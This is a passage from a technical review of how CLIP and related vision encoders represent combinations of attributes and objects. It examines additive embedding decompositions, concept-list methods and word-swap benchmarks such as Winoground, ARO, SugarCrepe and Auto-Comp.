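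They estimate the vector for a missing combination from the pairs that do have photographs. The vector for "leather" is the average over the leather items in the training set, the vector for "sandals" is the average over the sandals, and their sum represents leather sandals even if no training picture shows any. Averaging can mix up the parts (worked here). If the only leather items in the training set were boots, the average for "leather" would include the whole vector for "boots", even if the embeddings were perfectly additive. Fitting all the parts jointly by least squares would reduce this problem.

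### How well the sums classify

Berasi and colleagues tested the sums by using them as class vectors in place of captions. The test includes pairs with and without training photographs. Adding a constant to the scores of the unseen pairs raises accuracy on them at the expense of the seen ones, and the measure is the area under the resulting curve, out of 100. In the closed setting the model chooses among pairs that occur in the dataset, and in the open setting among all possible pairs. With CLIP ViT-L/14, the results were:

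| Class vectors | UT-Zappos, closed | UT-Zappos, open | MIT-States, closed | MIT-States, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 4.4 | 2.3 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| Text sums, curved method | 6.4 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Image sums, flat method | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Image sums, curved method | 13.9 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 1.8 |

The image sums did much better than captions on the shoes of UT-Zappos, but they had the advantage of coming from labelled photographs of the same kind as the test images. This advantage was greatest where photographs were plentiful. On average, Berasi and colleagues had about 1,400 images per attribute and 1,900 per object for UT-Zappos, but only 260 and 120 for MIT-States. The advantage also depended on the model. With the stronger SigLIP, image sums scored about the same as captions on UT-Zappos (24.7 against 24.6) and about half as high on MIT-States (11.9 against 22.2).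 Weighting the photographs by CLIP's scores contributed little, since the closed results for ViT-L/14 were 13.6 and 8.2 with equal weights.

Berasi and colleagues conclude from the flat method's failure that image embeddings are not close to additive unless one allows for curvature, but this may overstate its role. According to the supplement to *Not Only Text* (2025), the average UT-Zappos image is 0.49 radians (28 degrees) from the centre. At that angle, the curved method's vector is only 4% longer than a straight projection onto the plane. At the MIT-States average of 0.78 radians, it is 11% longer.

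Vector length is another possible explanation for the gap between the curved and flat methods. The curved method always produces class vectors of length one. The flat method, as defined, doesn't rescale its sums, so under a dot product a long class vector can score higher than a shorter one that points closer to the image. Rescaling the flat sums to length one would show how much of the gap is due to curvature.

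The method also reduced bias. To classify birds in Waterbirds, Berasi and colleagues used only the vectors for "landbird" and "waterbird", each averaged equally over land and water backgrounds. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups rose from 44.4% with ordinary prompts to 86.4%, compared with 64.6% from averaging text prompts. For hair colour in CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.4% to 87.5%. FairerCLIP, a method designed for this task, reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 85.2% on CelebA. Like the gains from averaging text prompts, these gains are weak evidence of additivity.

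Another limitation is that a sum of two object vectors may be hard to distinguish from the embedding of one intermediate object. When Berasi and colleagues fed such sums to a version of Stable Diffusion that turns CLIP image embeddings into pictures, "cat" plus "tiger" produced a single animal with features of both, and "tiger" plus "horse" produced something close to a zebra.

The approach also applies to MERU, a model whose embeddings lie in a hyperbolic space rather than on a sphere. On UT-Zappos, the curved image sums scored 4.7 with MERU, against 1.4 for captions and 0.7 for flat sums. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) extends the framework to Euclidean and hyperbolic models.

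### Recognising new combinations

With additive embeddings, a model can recognise a combination of properties it has never seen. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers from scratch to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and controlled how many of the possible combinations appeared in training. When each property had three values and each value appeared in two combinations, the classifiers were nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but digit recognition fell by about 78% on new ones. In a similar setting, performance on new combinations still dropped by 60–80% after training on four times as many images of the same combinations.

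Training on more varied combinations helped. When training covered more than three quarters of the possible combinations, sums of separate vectors explained more than 80% of the variance, and vectors for different properties were nearly at right angles. Accuracy on new combinations then exceeded 90% on most datasets. With moderate coverage, linear probes trained on all combinations already recovered both properties perfectly, although the features were not yet strongly additive. The accuracies on new combinations are somewhat inflated because Uselis and colleagues used the test set to choose when to stop training.

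They also prove that two combinations per value are enough if the embeddings are exactly additive and the parts are sufficiently independent. This is because three corners of a parallelogram determine the fourth, and further combinations follow as long as the known ones form a connected chain.

Existing models only partly meet this standard. Uselis and colleagues estimated the separate vectors from two combinations per value, then used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, did best on shape, size and orientation. Both models could exceed 90% accuracy on some properties, but neither was reliable on all.

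Uselis and colleagues' 2026 study of linear and orthogonal representations measured additive structure directly in CLIP, SigLIP and several generations of DINO. On the whitened version of $R^2$, trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, while a CLIP-type image encoder with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42. The average cosine between directions for different properties was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models and 0.32 in the encoder with random weights, so training made these directions much closer to orthogonal.

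Models with higher $R^2$ were also better at recognising new combinations, as measured by linear probes trained on 10% of the combinations and tested on another 10%. This correlation held on three datasets and for models trained with and without captions. It fits the researchers' theory that this kind of generalisation requires additive embeddings, but better models might improve on both measures for other reasons.

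None of this tests binding, since a model with no interaction terms at all could get every answer right.

### Additivity without captions

Image encoders can learn to represent colours and objects separately without being matched to captions that name them with separate words. DINO models are trained without captions, and their $R^2$ is similar to CLIP's. The classifiers trained from scratch also became additive without text, although their labels did name each property separately.

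The additive structure more likely comes from the images themselves. In the rendered datasets, the same colours recur with many shapes, so a model can represent them efficiently by reusing one direction for each colour. The random encoder's scores suggest that network design and pixel statistics account for part of the structure before any training. Captions may still influence which properties become additive. They often mention colour, which could explain CLIP's advantage on colour, whereas DINOv2's training randomly alters the colours of its images, which makes colour less useful to the model.

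Additive structure is therefore not unique to models trained with CLIP's contrastive loss. Uselis and colleagues found that sums of object vectors fit DINOv2's embeddings about as well as CLIP's, even for two-object scenes.

The arrangement of embeddings may not reveal whether they bind. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) tested whether binding can be read from the relative positions of image embeddings. CLIP, DINOv2 and the image-only model MAE all scored near or below chance (25%) with cosine similarity, nearest neighbours or local principal components. Barlow Twins and VICReg, which are trained to make the components of their embeddings uncorrelated, reached about 44% with cosine similarity. The training objective therefore seems to affect how accessible binding is, even among models trained without text.

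### Lists of named concepts

Berasi's and Uselis's methods need labelled images to find the parts of an embedding. Another approach takes the parts from CLIP's text encoder, so each part already has a name.

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) writes an image embedding as a weighted sum of the text embeddings of a few words. Let $z$ be the image embedding, $c_j$ the vector for word $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. For each image separately, SpLiCE looks for the weights that minimise

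$$\Big\|z-\sum_j w_j c_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second drives most weights to zero. The method's justification assumes that a concept has the same vector in images as in text, which the modality gap contradicts. One could subtract a constant gap, but Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* that image and text embeddings also differ in their geometry, which limits how exactly one can be built from the other.

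Their own method, GRACE, therefore aims to preserve the similarities between images instead of the exact embeddings. It computes the cosine similarity between an image and every word in a vocabulary, and a small network reduces the influence of irrelevant words. A softmax turns the results into weights. GRACE then takes the weighted sum of the word vectors and rotates it towards the region of image embeddings. Training rewards reconstructions that are closer to their own image than to others and that have the same cosine similarities to each other as the originals. Further loss terms favour short word lists and similar lists for images of the same category. Peirone and colleagues say that the word-matching step exploits CLIP's bag-of-words behaviour.

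They tested both methods by replacing the embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/32 with the reconstructions. Faithfulness measures how often these lead to the same answer as the originals:

| | CLIP | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 61.9% | 42.9% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet, faithfulness | – | 51.3% | 60.2% |
| COCO, right caption ranked first | 51.9% | 32.3% | 41.8% |
| COCO, faithfulness for first rank | – | 38.1% | 54.8% |

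GRACE is more faithful than SpLiCE, but about 40% of its ImageNet answers still differ from CLIP's. The comparison somewhat favours GRACE, because it was trained on ImageNet and its vocabulary came from ImageNet captions, while SpLiCE used a general web vocabulary. On a dataset of flower species, GRACE's accuracy was 32.1%, compared with 63.4% for the original embeddings.

The lists nevertheless capture content that people care about. On pairs of videos, with a newer model in place of CLIP, the similarity of GRACE's weights correlated at 0.56 with human judgements, compared with 0.52 for a similarity score based on that model's full embeddings. The lists also include associations, with "Chile" and "indonesia" among the strongest concepts for volcanoes and "tokyo" the strongest for rickshaws. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) warns that even noise can produce components that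 look meaningful. It proposes a test based on rotation, which disturbs genuine concept directions but leaves random noise statistically unchanged.

*The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) replaces the word vectors with learned prototypes on the sphere and describes an image by the probability that it belongs to each prototype. These descriptions match human captions better than SpLiCE's do, and computing one takes 9.8 milliseconds, compared with 132.7 for the next most accurate method.

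However accurate such a list is, it doesn't say which concepts belong together, because swapping the colours of a red cube and a blue sphere leaves the ideal list unchanged. SpLiCE's formula shows how the pairing can drop out (worked here). Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\|z\|^2-2\sum_j w_j\,(c_j\cdot z)+\Big\|\sum_j w_j c_j\Big\|^2$$

Since every $z$ has length one, the weights depend on the image only through its scores with individual words. Two scenes with the same scores therefore get the same weights. In practice, swapped scenes may have slightly different scores, and so slightly different weights, but a reader can't tell from a change from 0.20 to 0.21 for "red" that the cube is red.

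Adding phrases such as "red cube" to the vocabulary would give the pairing its own entry, but it wouldn't make the weights reliable. Both methods would still depend on how well the image matches the phrase, and matching between images and text fails in word-swap tests.

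## Two-object scenes as sums of objects or sums of concepts

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis and colleagues measured how well object-level and concept-level sums fit the embeddings of scenes with two objects. They propose that scene embeddings decompose first into objects and then into concepts. For a red cube and a blue sphere, with $u$ for the vector of each part:

$$f(s)\approx u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}\approx u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}+u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{sphere}}$$

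If the second step were exact, the pairing would be lost, so the size and content of the error in that step matter more than the overall fit.

### The scenes and the vectors

Estimating a vector for each object requires scenes that pair it with many others. In PUG:SPARE, which Koishigarina and colleagues rendered in a game engine, each scene shows two different animals from a set of 12, in two different colours from a set of eight. That gives 3,696 combinations, or 7,392 if left and right count separately. Each combination appears with four backgrounds and three depth arrangements.

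Uselis and colleagues also used CLEVR, which shows cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, and a flat version, CLEVR-2D, with squares, circles and triangles. Each dataset has 576 two-object scenes. For the text encoder, they generated captions of the form "a [adjective] [noun] and a [adjective] [noun]". Their appendix describes 10,000 of these, but the chance levels in their results imply 160,000.

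The vector for "red lion" is the average embedding of all scenes that contain a red lion. In PUG:SPARE these are 154 of the 7,392 scenes, and because the other animal varies, its contribution largely averages out. A second version uses separate averages for scenes that list the red lion first and scenes that list it second. A third uses scenes in which the object appears alone. The vector for "red" is the average over all scenes that contain something red. Every such average includes the overall mean, which has to be subtracted before adding the vectors, as with ideal words.

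### How well object vectors fit

Besides $R^2$, the researchers used retrieval and probing to judge the sums. Retrieval checks whether the real embedding closest to the sum belongs to the right scene. Probing checks whether a linear probe ranks the objects present above all the absent ones. The retrieval and probing scores below use position-dependent vectors.

| Scenes | Model | $R^2$ without position | $R^2$ with position | Retrieval | Probing |
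|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Untrained | 0.47 | 0.69 | 42% | 82% |
| Text | CLIP | 0.90 | 0.92 | 97% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE | Untrained | 0.47 | 0.53 | 25% | 90% |
| PUG:SPARE | CLIP | 0.75 | 0.84 | 93% | 98% |
| PUG:SPARE | DINOv2 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 86% | 98% |
| CLEVR | CLIP | 0.78 | 0.83 | 94% | 96% |
| CLEVR | DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 86% | 96% |
| CLEVR-2D | CLIP | 0.75 | 0.77 | 82% | 99% |
| CLEVR-2D | DINOv2 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 68% | 97% |

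The number of adjustable vectors does not explain these fits. PUG:SPARE has only 96 objects for 7,392 scenes, and $R^2$ fell to 0.01 when the researchers replaced the embeddings with random vectors.

As with single objects, untrained networks already show some additive structure, but training greatly improves retrieval, from 25% to 93% on PUG:SPARE. The trained and untrained image encoders score almost the same on probing. This is partly expected, because each sum is built from the vectors of the correct objects, and the probe only has to tell those vectors apart.

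DINOv2 has a slightly higher $R^2$ than CLIP on all three image sets but lower retrieval. One possible reason is that DINOv2 places different shapes far apart and similar colours close together, as the researchers saw in two-dimensional maps of the embeddings. A sum that gets the shapes right would then explain most of the variance, even if a small error in colour leads to the wrong scene.

### How well concept vectors fit

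The next comparison splits the fit into its two steps. Each cell gives $R^2$ without and then with position.

| Encoder | Scenes from objects | Objects from concepts | Scenes from concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, text | 0.47 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.39 / 0.56 |
| CLIP, text | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Untrained, image | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.25 / 0.57 | 0.14 / 0.34 |
| CLIP, image | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.35 / 0.83 | 0.30 / 0.71 |

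Uselis and colleagues attribute the highest scores from concepts, 0.84 for text and 0.71 for images, to a "bag-of-concepts representation". But these are the scores with position, so they probably don't describe a bag of concepts. The paper defines only one kind of concept vector, which ignores position and would give the same score with and without it. The scores with position must therefore come from concept vectors that differ by position. Such vectors can distinguish a scene from its swap, so only the scores without position, 0.83 for text and 0.30 for images, measure a pure bag of concepts.

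The 0.30 is hard to reconcile with the other image scores, according to a calculation made for this report. If every ordered pair of objects occurs equally often, which is nearly true in PUG:SPARE, an object's vector changes with position at least as much as its colour and animal vectors do together. Ignoring position should therefore lower the score of a concept-level sum by no more than it lowers the score of an object-level sum. The object score drops by 0.09, from 0.84 to 0.75, so the concept score should drop from 0.71 to no less than about 0.62.

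The text scores fit this rule, with drops of 0.02 for objects and 0.01 for concepts. The image scores don't fit it for either the trained or the untrained encoder. A difference in how the researchers estimated the image vectors may explain this. A pure bag of concepts may well explain more than 30% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings.

### What the remaining variance can hold

With position included, object vectors explain 8 percentage points more variance than concept vectors for text and 13 points more for images. The interaction terms account for this difference, which is small compared with the contribution of the concepts but could still be important.

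*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two independent features of its input, one simple and one complex. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs. Yet in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complex one about 5%. Which colour goes with which animal is also a more complex property than which colours are present, so a similar imbalance in CLIP would not be surprising.

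CLIP's 93% retrieval score on PUG:SPARE shows that its embeddings are not a pure bag of concepts. If they were, every scene would have the same embedding as the scene with the colours exchanged, and retrieval could not reliably exceed 50%. Retrieval alone isn't enough to determine the form of the extra information, because concepts tagged with their positions would also separate the two scenes, although a linear probe couldn't reliably read from them which colour belongs to which object.

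Some of the remaining variance may be unrelated to pairing. Even object vectors with position leave 16% of the variance in PUG:SPARE unexplained, and some of this may reflect backgrounds, lighting or one animal partly hiding another.

### Replacing one object with another

If scenes are sums of objects, simple arithmetic should turn one scene into another. Uselis and colleagues took the embedding of a two-object scene, subtracted the vector of one object and added the vector of a replacement that differed in a single concept:

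$$\tilde z=f(s)-u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{green cube}}$$

Starting from a red cube and a blue sphere, the result should resemble the embedding of a green cube and a blue sphere. Retrieval checks whether that scene is the nearest one, and probing whether a linear probe finds the intended objects. The main results cover only scenes whose two objects have no concept in common. The appendix adds scenes with a shared concept, such as a red cube and a red sphere, and there the method works much less well. These are the scores with position-free object vectors:

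| Scenes and model | Retrieval, nothing shared | Retrieval, concept shared | Probing, nothing shared | Probing, concept shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, CLIP | 99% | 73% | 99% | 86% |
| CLEVR, CLIP | 100% | 38% | 98% | 77% |
| CLEVR, DINOv2 | 89% | 30% | 97% | 95% |
| CLEVR-2D, CLIP | 99% | 14% | 98% | 68% |
| PUG:SPARE, CLIP | 86% | – | 94% | – |

Vectors from pictures of a single object also work when no concept is shared. They give CLIP a retrieval score of 97% on CLEVR, so an object contributes much the same vector whether it is alone or next to another object. With a shared concept, the score is 8%.

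The researchers suggest that objects with a common concept overlap in the embedding, which makes it hard to remove one without affecting the other. But we argue that overlap alone can't be the reason. If the embedding were exactly the sum of the two object vectors, subtracting one would leave the other intact, however similar they were. The failures to remove one object cleanly therefore show that when two objects share a concept, the scene's embedding is not exactly the sum of their vectors.

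One way this could happen is that a repeated colour counts only once. Let $r$, $b$, $c$ and $s$ be vectors for red, blue, cube and sphere, all of length one and at right angles, and ignore interaction terms. A red cube and a red sphere would then have the embedding $r+c+s$ instead of $2r+c+s$. Replacing the red cube with a blue one gives

$$(r+c+s)-(r+c)+(b+c)=b+c+s$$

which is the embedding of a blue cube and a blue sphere. The edit has removed the sphere's red along with the cube's. At half strength, the result is $\tfrac12 r+\tfrac12 b+c+s$. This has a cosine of 0.95 with the intended $r+b+c+s$, and 0.91 with both the original scene and the all-blue one.

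The researchers found that weaker edits often work better when the objects share a concept, as this account predicts. The account is still a conjecture, but if it is right, CLIP's embeddings partly behave like a set of concepts, which records that red is present but not how many things are red.

### Three objects and more natural pictures

The decomposition also holds to some extent for scenes with three objects. On CLEVR, $R^2$ was 0.72 from object vectors and 0.67 from concept vectors, and retrieval was 76%. When objects partly hid each other, retrieval fell to 65%, while probing fell only from 93% to 91%. For captions with three objects, $R^2$ was 0.86 from object vectors and 0.83 from concept vectors.

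To get closer to photographs, Uselis and colleagues used Google's image generator Nano Banana 2 to make 625 pictures of two patterned objects, such as a striped mug next to a floral vase. There were five kinds of object and five patterns, and sizes, shapes and colours varied freely. The sum of two object vectors was closest to the right picture among all 625 in 54% of cases, compared with 0.16% by chance. With only four pictures to choose from, one of which had the patterns or objects exchanged, the sum was closest to the right one in 81% of cases. Editing led to the right picture among all 625 in 68% of cases. These scores are well below those for the rendered scenes, though each object vector came from relatively few pictures.

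Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested a simpler kind of sum on a larger scale. They pasted objects cut out of photographs onto 300,000 random backgrounds and compared each composite's embedding with the sum of the object and background embeddings. For encoders of similar size, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2.

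These numbers aren't comparable with $R^2$, because the researchers left in the mean, which inflates the cosines. Their results for text give an idea of how much. In CLIP, prompts for two different words, such as "bird" and "swamp", had an average cosine of 0.61. If the prompt with both words had that same cosine with each single-word prompt, its cosine with their sum would be 0.68 (calculated here). The measured value was 0.90, so the sum captures something specific to the pair.

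Objects in ordinary photographs may not have equal weight in the sum. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) uses SpLiCE to break down two pictures of a dog and a table into named concepts. "Dog" was among the strongest concepts when the dog was in the centre, but not when it was at the edge. This is a single example, but it suggests that a fixed vector for "dog" would fit worse when objects differ in size and position as much as they do in photographs.

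Vectors estimated from one kind of picture may also fail on another. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) looked for a consistent direction from "two" to "three" in 46 image encoders, using pictures of digits, fingers, dots and spheres. They always found one within each kind of picture, but when they applied it to another kind, it did better than chance in only 47% of cases. The figure was 18% for dry to wet and 82% for ancient to modern. A "red" or "cube" vector from CLEVR may therefore not describe how CLIP represents red things or cubes in photographs. Uselis and colleagues know of no real-world dataset with all the combinations needed to repeat their analysis.

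## Caption-choice tests on photographs and rendered scenes

Word-swap tests check whether CLIP's score uses any information its embeddings preserve about which attributes belong to which objects. Researchers began with photographs, which resemble CLIP's training data but are hard to control, and later moved to rendered and generated scenes.

### Winoground

Thrush and colleagues had four specialists in language and vision write the captions and find the photographs for Winoground's 400 items. Crowd workers saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. CLIP ViT-B/32 did far worse than people, and so did the best of the other models:

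| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Best other model on each score | 38.0% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

The best of the other models were UNITER, FLAVA and VinVL. All three process words and image regions together, but this was not enough to solve the task.

CLIP's image score is well below chance, so CLIP was not just guessing. One explanation (worked here) is that CLIP embeds the two captions almost identically. The photograph that fits their shared words better then gets the higher score with both captions, so CLIP fails the item. The text score is affected less, because two photographs usually differ in much more than the arrangement of their contents. Thrush and colleagues infer a similar fixed preference from items whose photographs come from the same series, on which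 most models, including CLIP, got a group score of zero.

Not every item tests binding. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, labelled the items that require something else and broke down CLIP's scores. An item can have more than one label:

| Label | Items | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words change meaning when moved | 30 | 76.7% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
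| A caption fits both images, or neither quite | 46 | 30.4% | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Key detail is hard to see | 38 | 15.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusual image | 56 | 25.0% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Unusual wording | 50 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Needs reasoning or world knowledge | 78 | 24.4% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| No label | 171 | 30.4% | 11.1% | 8.2% |

In one item with the first label, "leaves" is a noun in one caption and a verb in the other. CLIP can solve such items by recognising different things in the two pictures, and they are the only group on which it beat chance on all three scores. On the 171 items without a label, it did no better than on the whole set, so blurry details and odd wording don't explain its failure. Its text score on those 171 items is only about 1.6 standard errors above chance (calculated here).

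Diwan and colleagues also had CLIP pick the right caption for each image from all 800. It ranked the right caption first for 27% of images and in the top two for 48%. It seems that CLIP often finds the right pair of captions but can't reliably choose between them.

### ARO

Winoground is too small to measure particular attributes or relations precisely. The ARO benchmark (Attribution, Relation and Order) of Yuksekgonul and colleagues has 28,748 attribute items and 23,937 relation items. They kept only objects that spanned at least a quarter of the photograph's width and height before cropping, and dropped symmetric relations such as "next to". Chance is 50%:

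| Model | Attributes | Spatial relations | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62% | 56% | 61% |
| FLAVA | 73% | 34% | 20% |
| BLIP | 88% | 66% | 56% |
| X-VLM | 87% | 74% | 73% |

The relation scores are easy to misread because they weight every relation equally, however many items it has. "To the left of" and "to the right of" account for 15,482 of the relation items, or 65%. CLIP scored 49% on each, and no model scored above 52% on either. Some verbs have very few items, and CLIP's 10% on "grazing on" is based on ten items.

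Two further tasks ask whether a model prefers normal word order at all. The model sees a photograph from the COCO or Flickr30k collection and chooses among five captions, so chance is 20%. One is the original, such as "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair". The others shuffle its words in four ways:

- only the nouns and adjectives change places, which gives "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene"
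- only the remaining words change places
- groups of three words change places as blocks
- words change places within each group of three

CLIP chose the original caption 46% of the time on COCO and 59% on Flickr30k, so its text encoder can't be a perfect bag of words. But favoring normal English would be enough to beat chance here, even without matching the words to the picture.

### Wrong captions that text alone can rule out

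The attribute and relation items have the same weakness, because many of their wrong captions are implausible. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, measured how far a model can get without the image. They used Vera, a language model that estimates how plausible a statement is, and a second model that judges grammar. Each simply chose the caption it scored higher:

| | Attributes | Relations | COCO order | Flickr30k order |
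|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, no image | 82.6% | 61.7% | 59.8% | 63.5% |
| Grammar model, no image | 58.4% | 59.6% | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.3% | 51.1% | 37.1% | 47.2% |

CLIP's order scores here are about ten points lower than those Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported, so these scores depend on details of the setup. Its relation score of 51% is close to what we would expect given the large share of left-right items.

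These results make high scores hard to interpret. BLIP's 88% on attributes may not reflect good binding, because Vera reached 83% without seeing the images. Low scores are less affected, because the same text-only shortcut was available to CLIP and would have raised its score.

SugarCrepe, the benchmark that Hsieh and colleagues built in response, has 7,512 items based on COCO photographs. ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical. People then removed any that happened to fit the picture. For the last step, the researchers computed two gaps for each item, one for plausibility and one for grammar:

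$$g=M(\text{correct caption})-M(\text{wrong caption})$$

where $M$ is the score from the text-only model. They placed the items on a grid according to their two gaps and kept equal numbers in each cell and in the cell with the opposite gaps. For every item where the correct caption sounds better, there is now one where the wrong caption sounds better by about the same amount. Both text-only models consequently score 49–50%.

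The benchmark also includes wrong captions that replace or add something, which makes it possible to compare swaps with simpler errors:

| How the wrong caption differs | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Best of 17 CLIP models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 90.9% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Attribute replaced | 80.1% | 88.1% | 99% |
| Relation replaced | 69.2% | 74.8% | 97% |
| Object added | 77.2% | 93.1% | 99% |
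| Attribute added | 68.8% | 86.1% | 99% |
| Objects swapped | 61.4% | 67.5% | 99% |
| Attributes swapped | 64.0% | 74.9% | 100% |

CLIP ViT-B/32 picks the right caption nine times out of ten when the wrong one replaces an object, but does only slightly better than chance when the wrong one swaps two objects. It scores 64% on swapped attributes, close to its 61% on ARO, even though the captions here, unlike ARO's, are equally plausible. CLIP evidently gained little from ARO's shortcut of picking the more plausible caption, unlike some models that researchers later tuned on swapped captions.

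Scores improve slowly with more training data and larger models. On swapped attributes, a model trained on 13 million image-caption pairs scored 50%, and the best score came from a model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on two billion pairs. Small differences between models mean little, since there are only 246 object swaps and a score on them has a standard error of about three points (calculated here). SugarCrepe removes only two biases, so the text may still contain other clues.

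### Rendered scenes and classical composition models

No arrangement of simple shapes is less plausible than another. Lewis and colleagues rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours and gave CLIP five labels for each picture, so chance accuracy is 20%. In the two-object task, each label names only one object. If the scene contains a red cube and a yellow sphere and the right answer is "red cube", the wrong labels are "red sphere", "yellow cube" and two random ones. In the relational task, the wrong labels for "cube behind sphere" include "sphere behind cube" and "cube in front of sphere". The other two wrong labels each replace one of the objects.

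They compared CLIP with several of the composition rules that linguists had developed for word vectors. These models learned their own vectors or matrices for the words, and training adjusted them to match CLIP's image embeddings, which stayed fixed. The role-filler model binds each word to its grammatical role by circular convolution and adds the results. "Seen" means accuracy on the training scenes, and "unseen" means scenes whose right answer was never a right answer in training:

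| Text model | One object, unseen | Two objects, seen | Two objects, unseen | Relations, seen | Relations, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 92.4% | 27.0% | 31.4% | 26.8% | 0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 78.5% | 86.9% | 0.3% | 49.6% | 0% |
| Addition | 85.2% | 32.5% | 21.4% | 25.4% | 25.5% |
| Multiplication | 5.4% | 86.7% | 0.1% | 25.7% | 25.8% |
| Circular convolution | 4.1% | 46.3% | 0.3% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
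| Matrix times vector | 0.9% | 99.4% | 0.1% | 67.2% | 0% |
| Role-filler | 80.6% | 25.2% | 20.4% | 25.2% | 22.8% |

Unchanged CLIP did not train on any of these scenes, so for it "seen" and "unseen" are just different sets of questions. Its accuracy falls from 92% with one object to 31% with two, which shows that it recognises the colours and shapes but doesn't pair them. Such a model can rule out the random labels and guess among the remaining three, scoring about 33%. If its label vectors are exact sums, it would score 25%, because the right label wins only if its colour and shape both happen to outscore those of the other object (calculated here). CLIP's scores of 27% and 31% are between these two figures. Nearly all its wrong answers had either the right colour or the right shape.

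The score of zero on relations is more surprising, because guessing would give 20%. The unseen scenes all show a cylinder in front of a cube, and the right label is either "cylinder in front of cube" or "cube behind cylinder". CLIP never chose a label with a wrong object. Exactly half its errors swapped the objects, and the other half reversed the relation. CLIP would produce this pattern if it always chose the same false label, such as "cylinder behind cube", because that label swaps the objects of one right answer and reverses the relation of the other (worked here). Its choice would then not depend on the image.

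An additive score can't rank the correct combinations for both objects in a scene above the swapped ones, so its accuracy can't exceed 50% on a test that covers each object equally often. Order-blind rules also score about 25% on relations, because they select the right relation half the time and then can't distinguish "cube behind sphere" from "sphere behind cube".

The more flexible rules learned the training combinations, but their accuracy on new ones was nearly zero, far below chance. The held-out combinations had appeared in training only as wrong answers, so these models could do better in training by giving them low scores. Lewis and colleagues tried to correct for such a bias in versions of CLIP with trained word vectors. The correction raised accuracy on new combinations from 89% to 96% with one object but didn't help with two.

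### Newer models and repeated words

Rendered shapes look little like CLIP's training images. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) instead used an image generator to make realistic pictures with controlled content, covering 250 kinds of object in 20 colours. Automatic checks discarded pictures with the wrong objects or colours. Only 26% of the two-object colour scenes on a white background passed, and 3% of the three-object ones, so image generators have trouble with binding too. A language model that chose captions without seeing the pictures scored close to chance.

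The swap test offers every way of assigning the colours to the objects, which makes two captions for two objects and six for three. The confusion test also allows repeats, such as "a red cube and a red sphere". That makes 16 captions for two objects and 729 for three. These are the results for colours on a white background:

| Model | Two objects, swap | Two objects, confusion | Three objects, swap | Three objects, confusion |
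|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 55.2% | 34.3% | 15.5% | 3.0% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 70.6% | 49.1% | 15.9% | 11.0% |
| SigLIP 2 Giant | 74.0% | 54.3% | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.3% | 71.4% | 84.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 66.0% | 89.8% | 31.6% |
| InternVL3 14B | 90.3% | 74.8% | 82.5% | 39.8% |
| Chance | 50% | 6.3% | 16.7% | 0.1% |

The first three are contrastive encoders. SigLIP models mostly beat CLIP models. Their training loss scores each image-caption pair separately instead of ranking a batch. Sbrolli and colleagues attribute the advantage to the combination of this loss and different training data, but their comparison can't separate the two. With three objects, all 20 contrastive encoders were close to chance on swaps.

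The last three are generative models, which process image and text together and write an answer. They handled swaps of two objects well and did nearly as well with three. Gemma 3 was also used to check the colours of the pictures, which could have favoured it, but the other two scored slightly higher on two-object swaps.

The confusion test was much harder for the generative models, although people scored about 96%. Sbrolli and colleagues conclude that repeated words reveal a weakness beyond bag-of-words behaviour. The lower scores alone are weak evidence for this, because choosing among 16 captions is harder than choosing between two. Their formula also counts every order of the objects, so the 16 captions include "a blue sphere and a red cube", which is also correct. The high human scores suggest that the researchers excluded such captions or accepted them as right.

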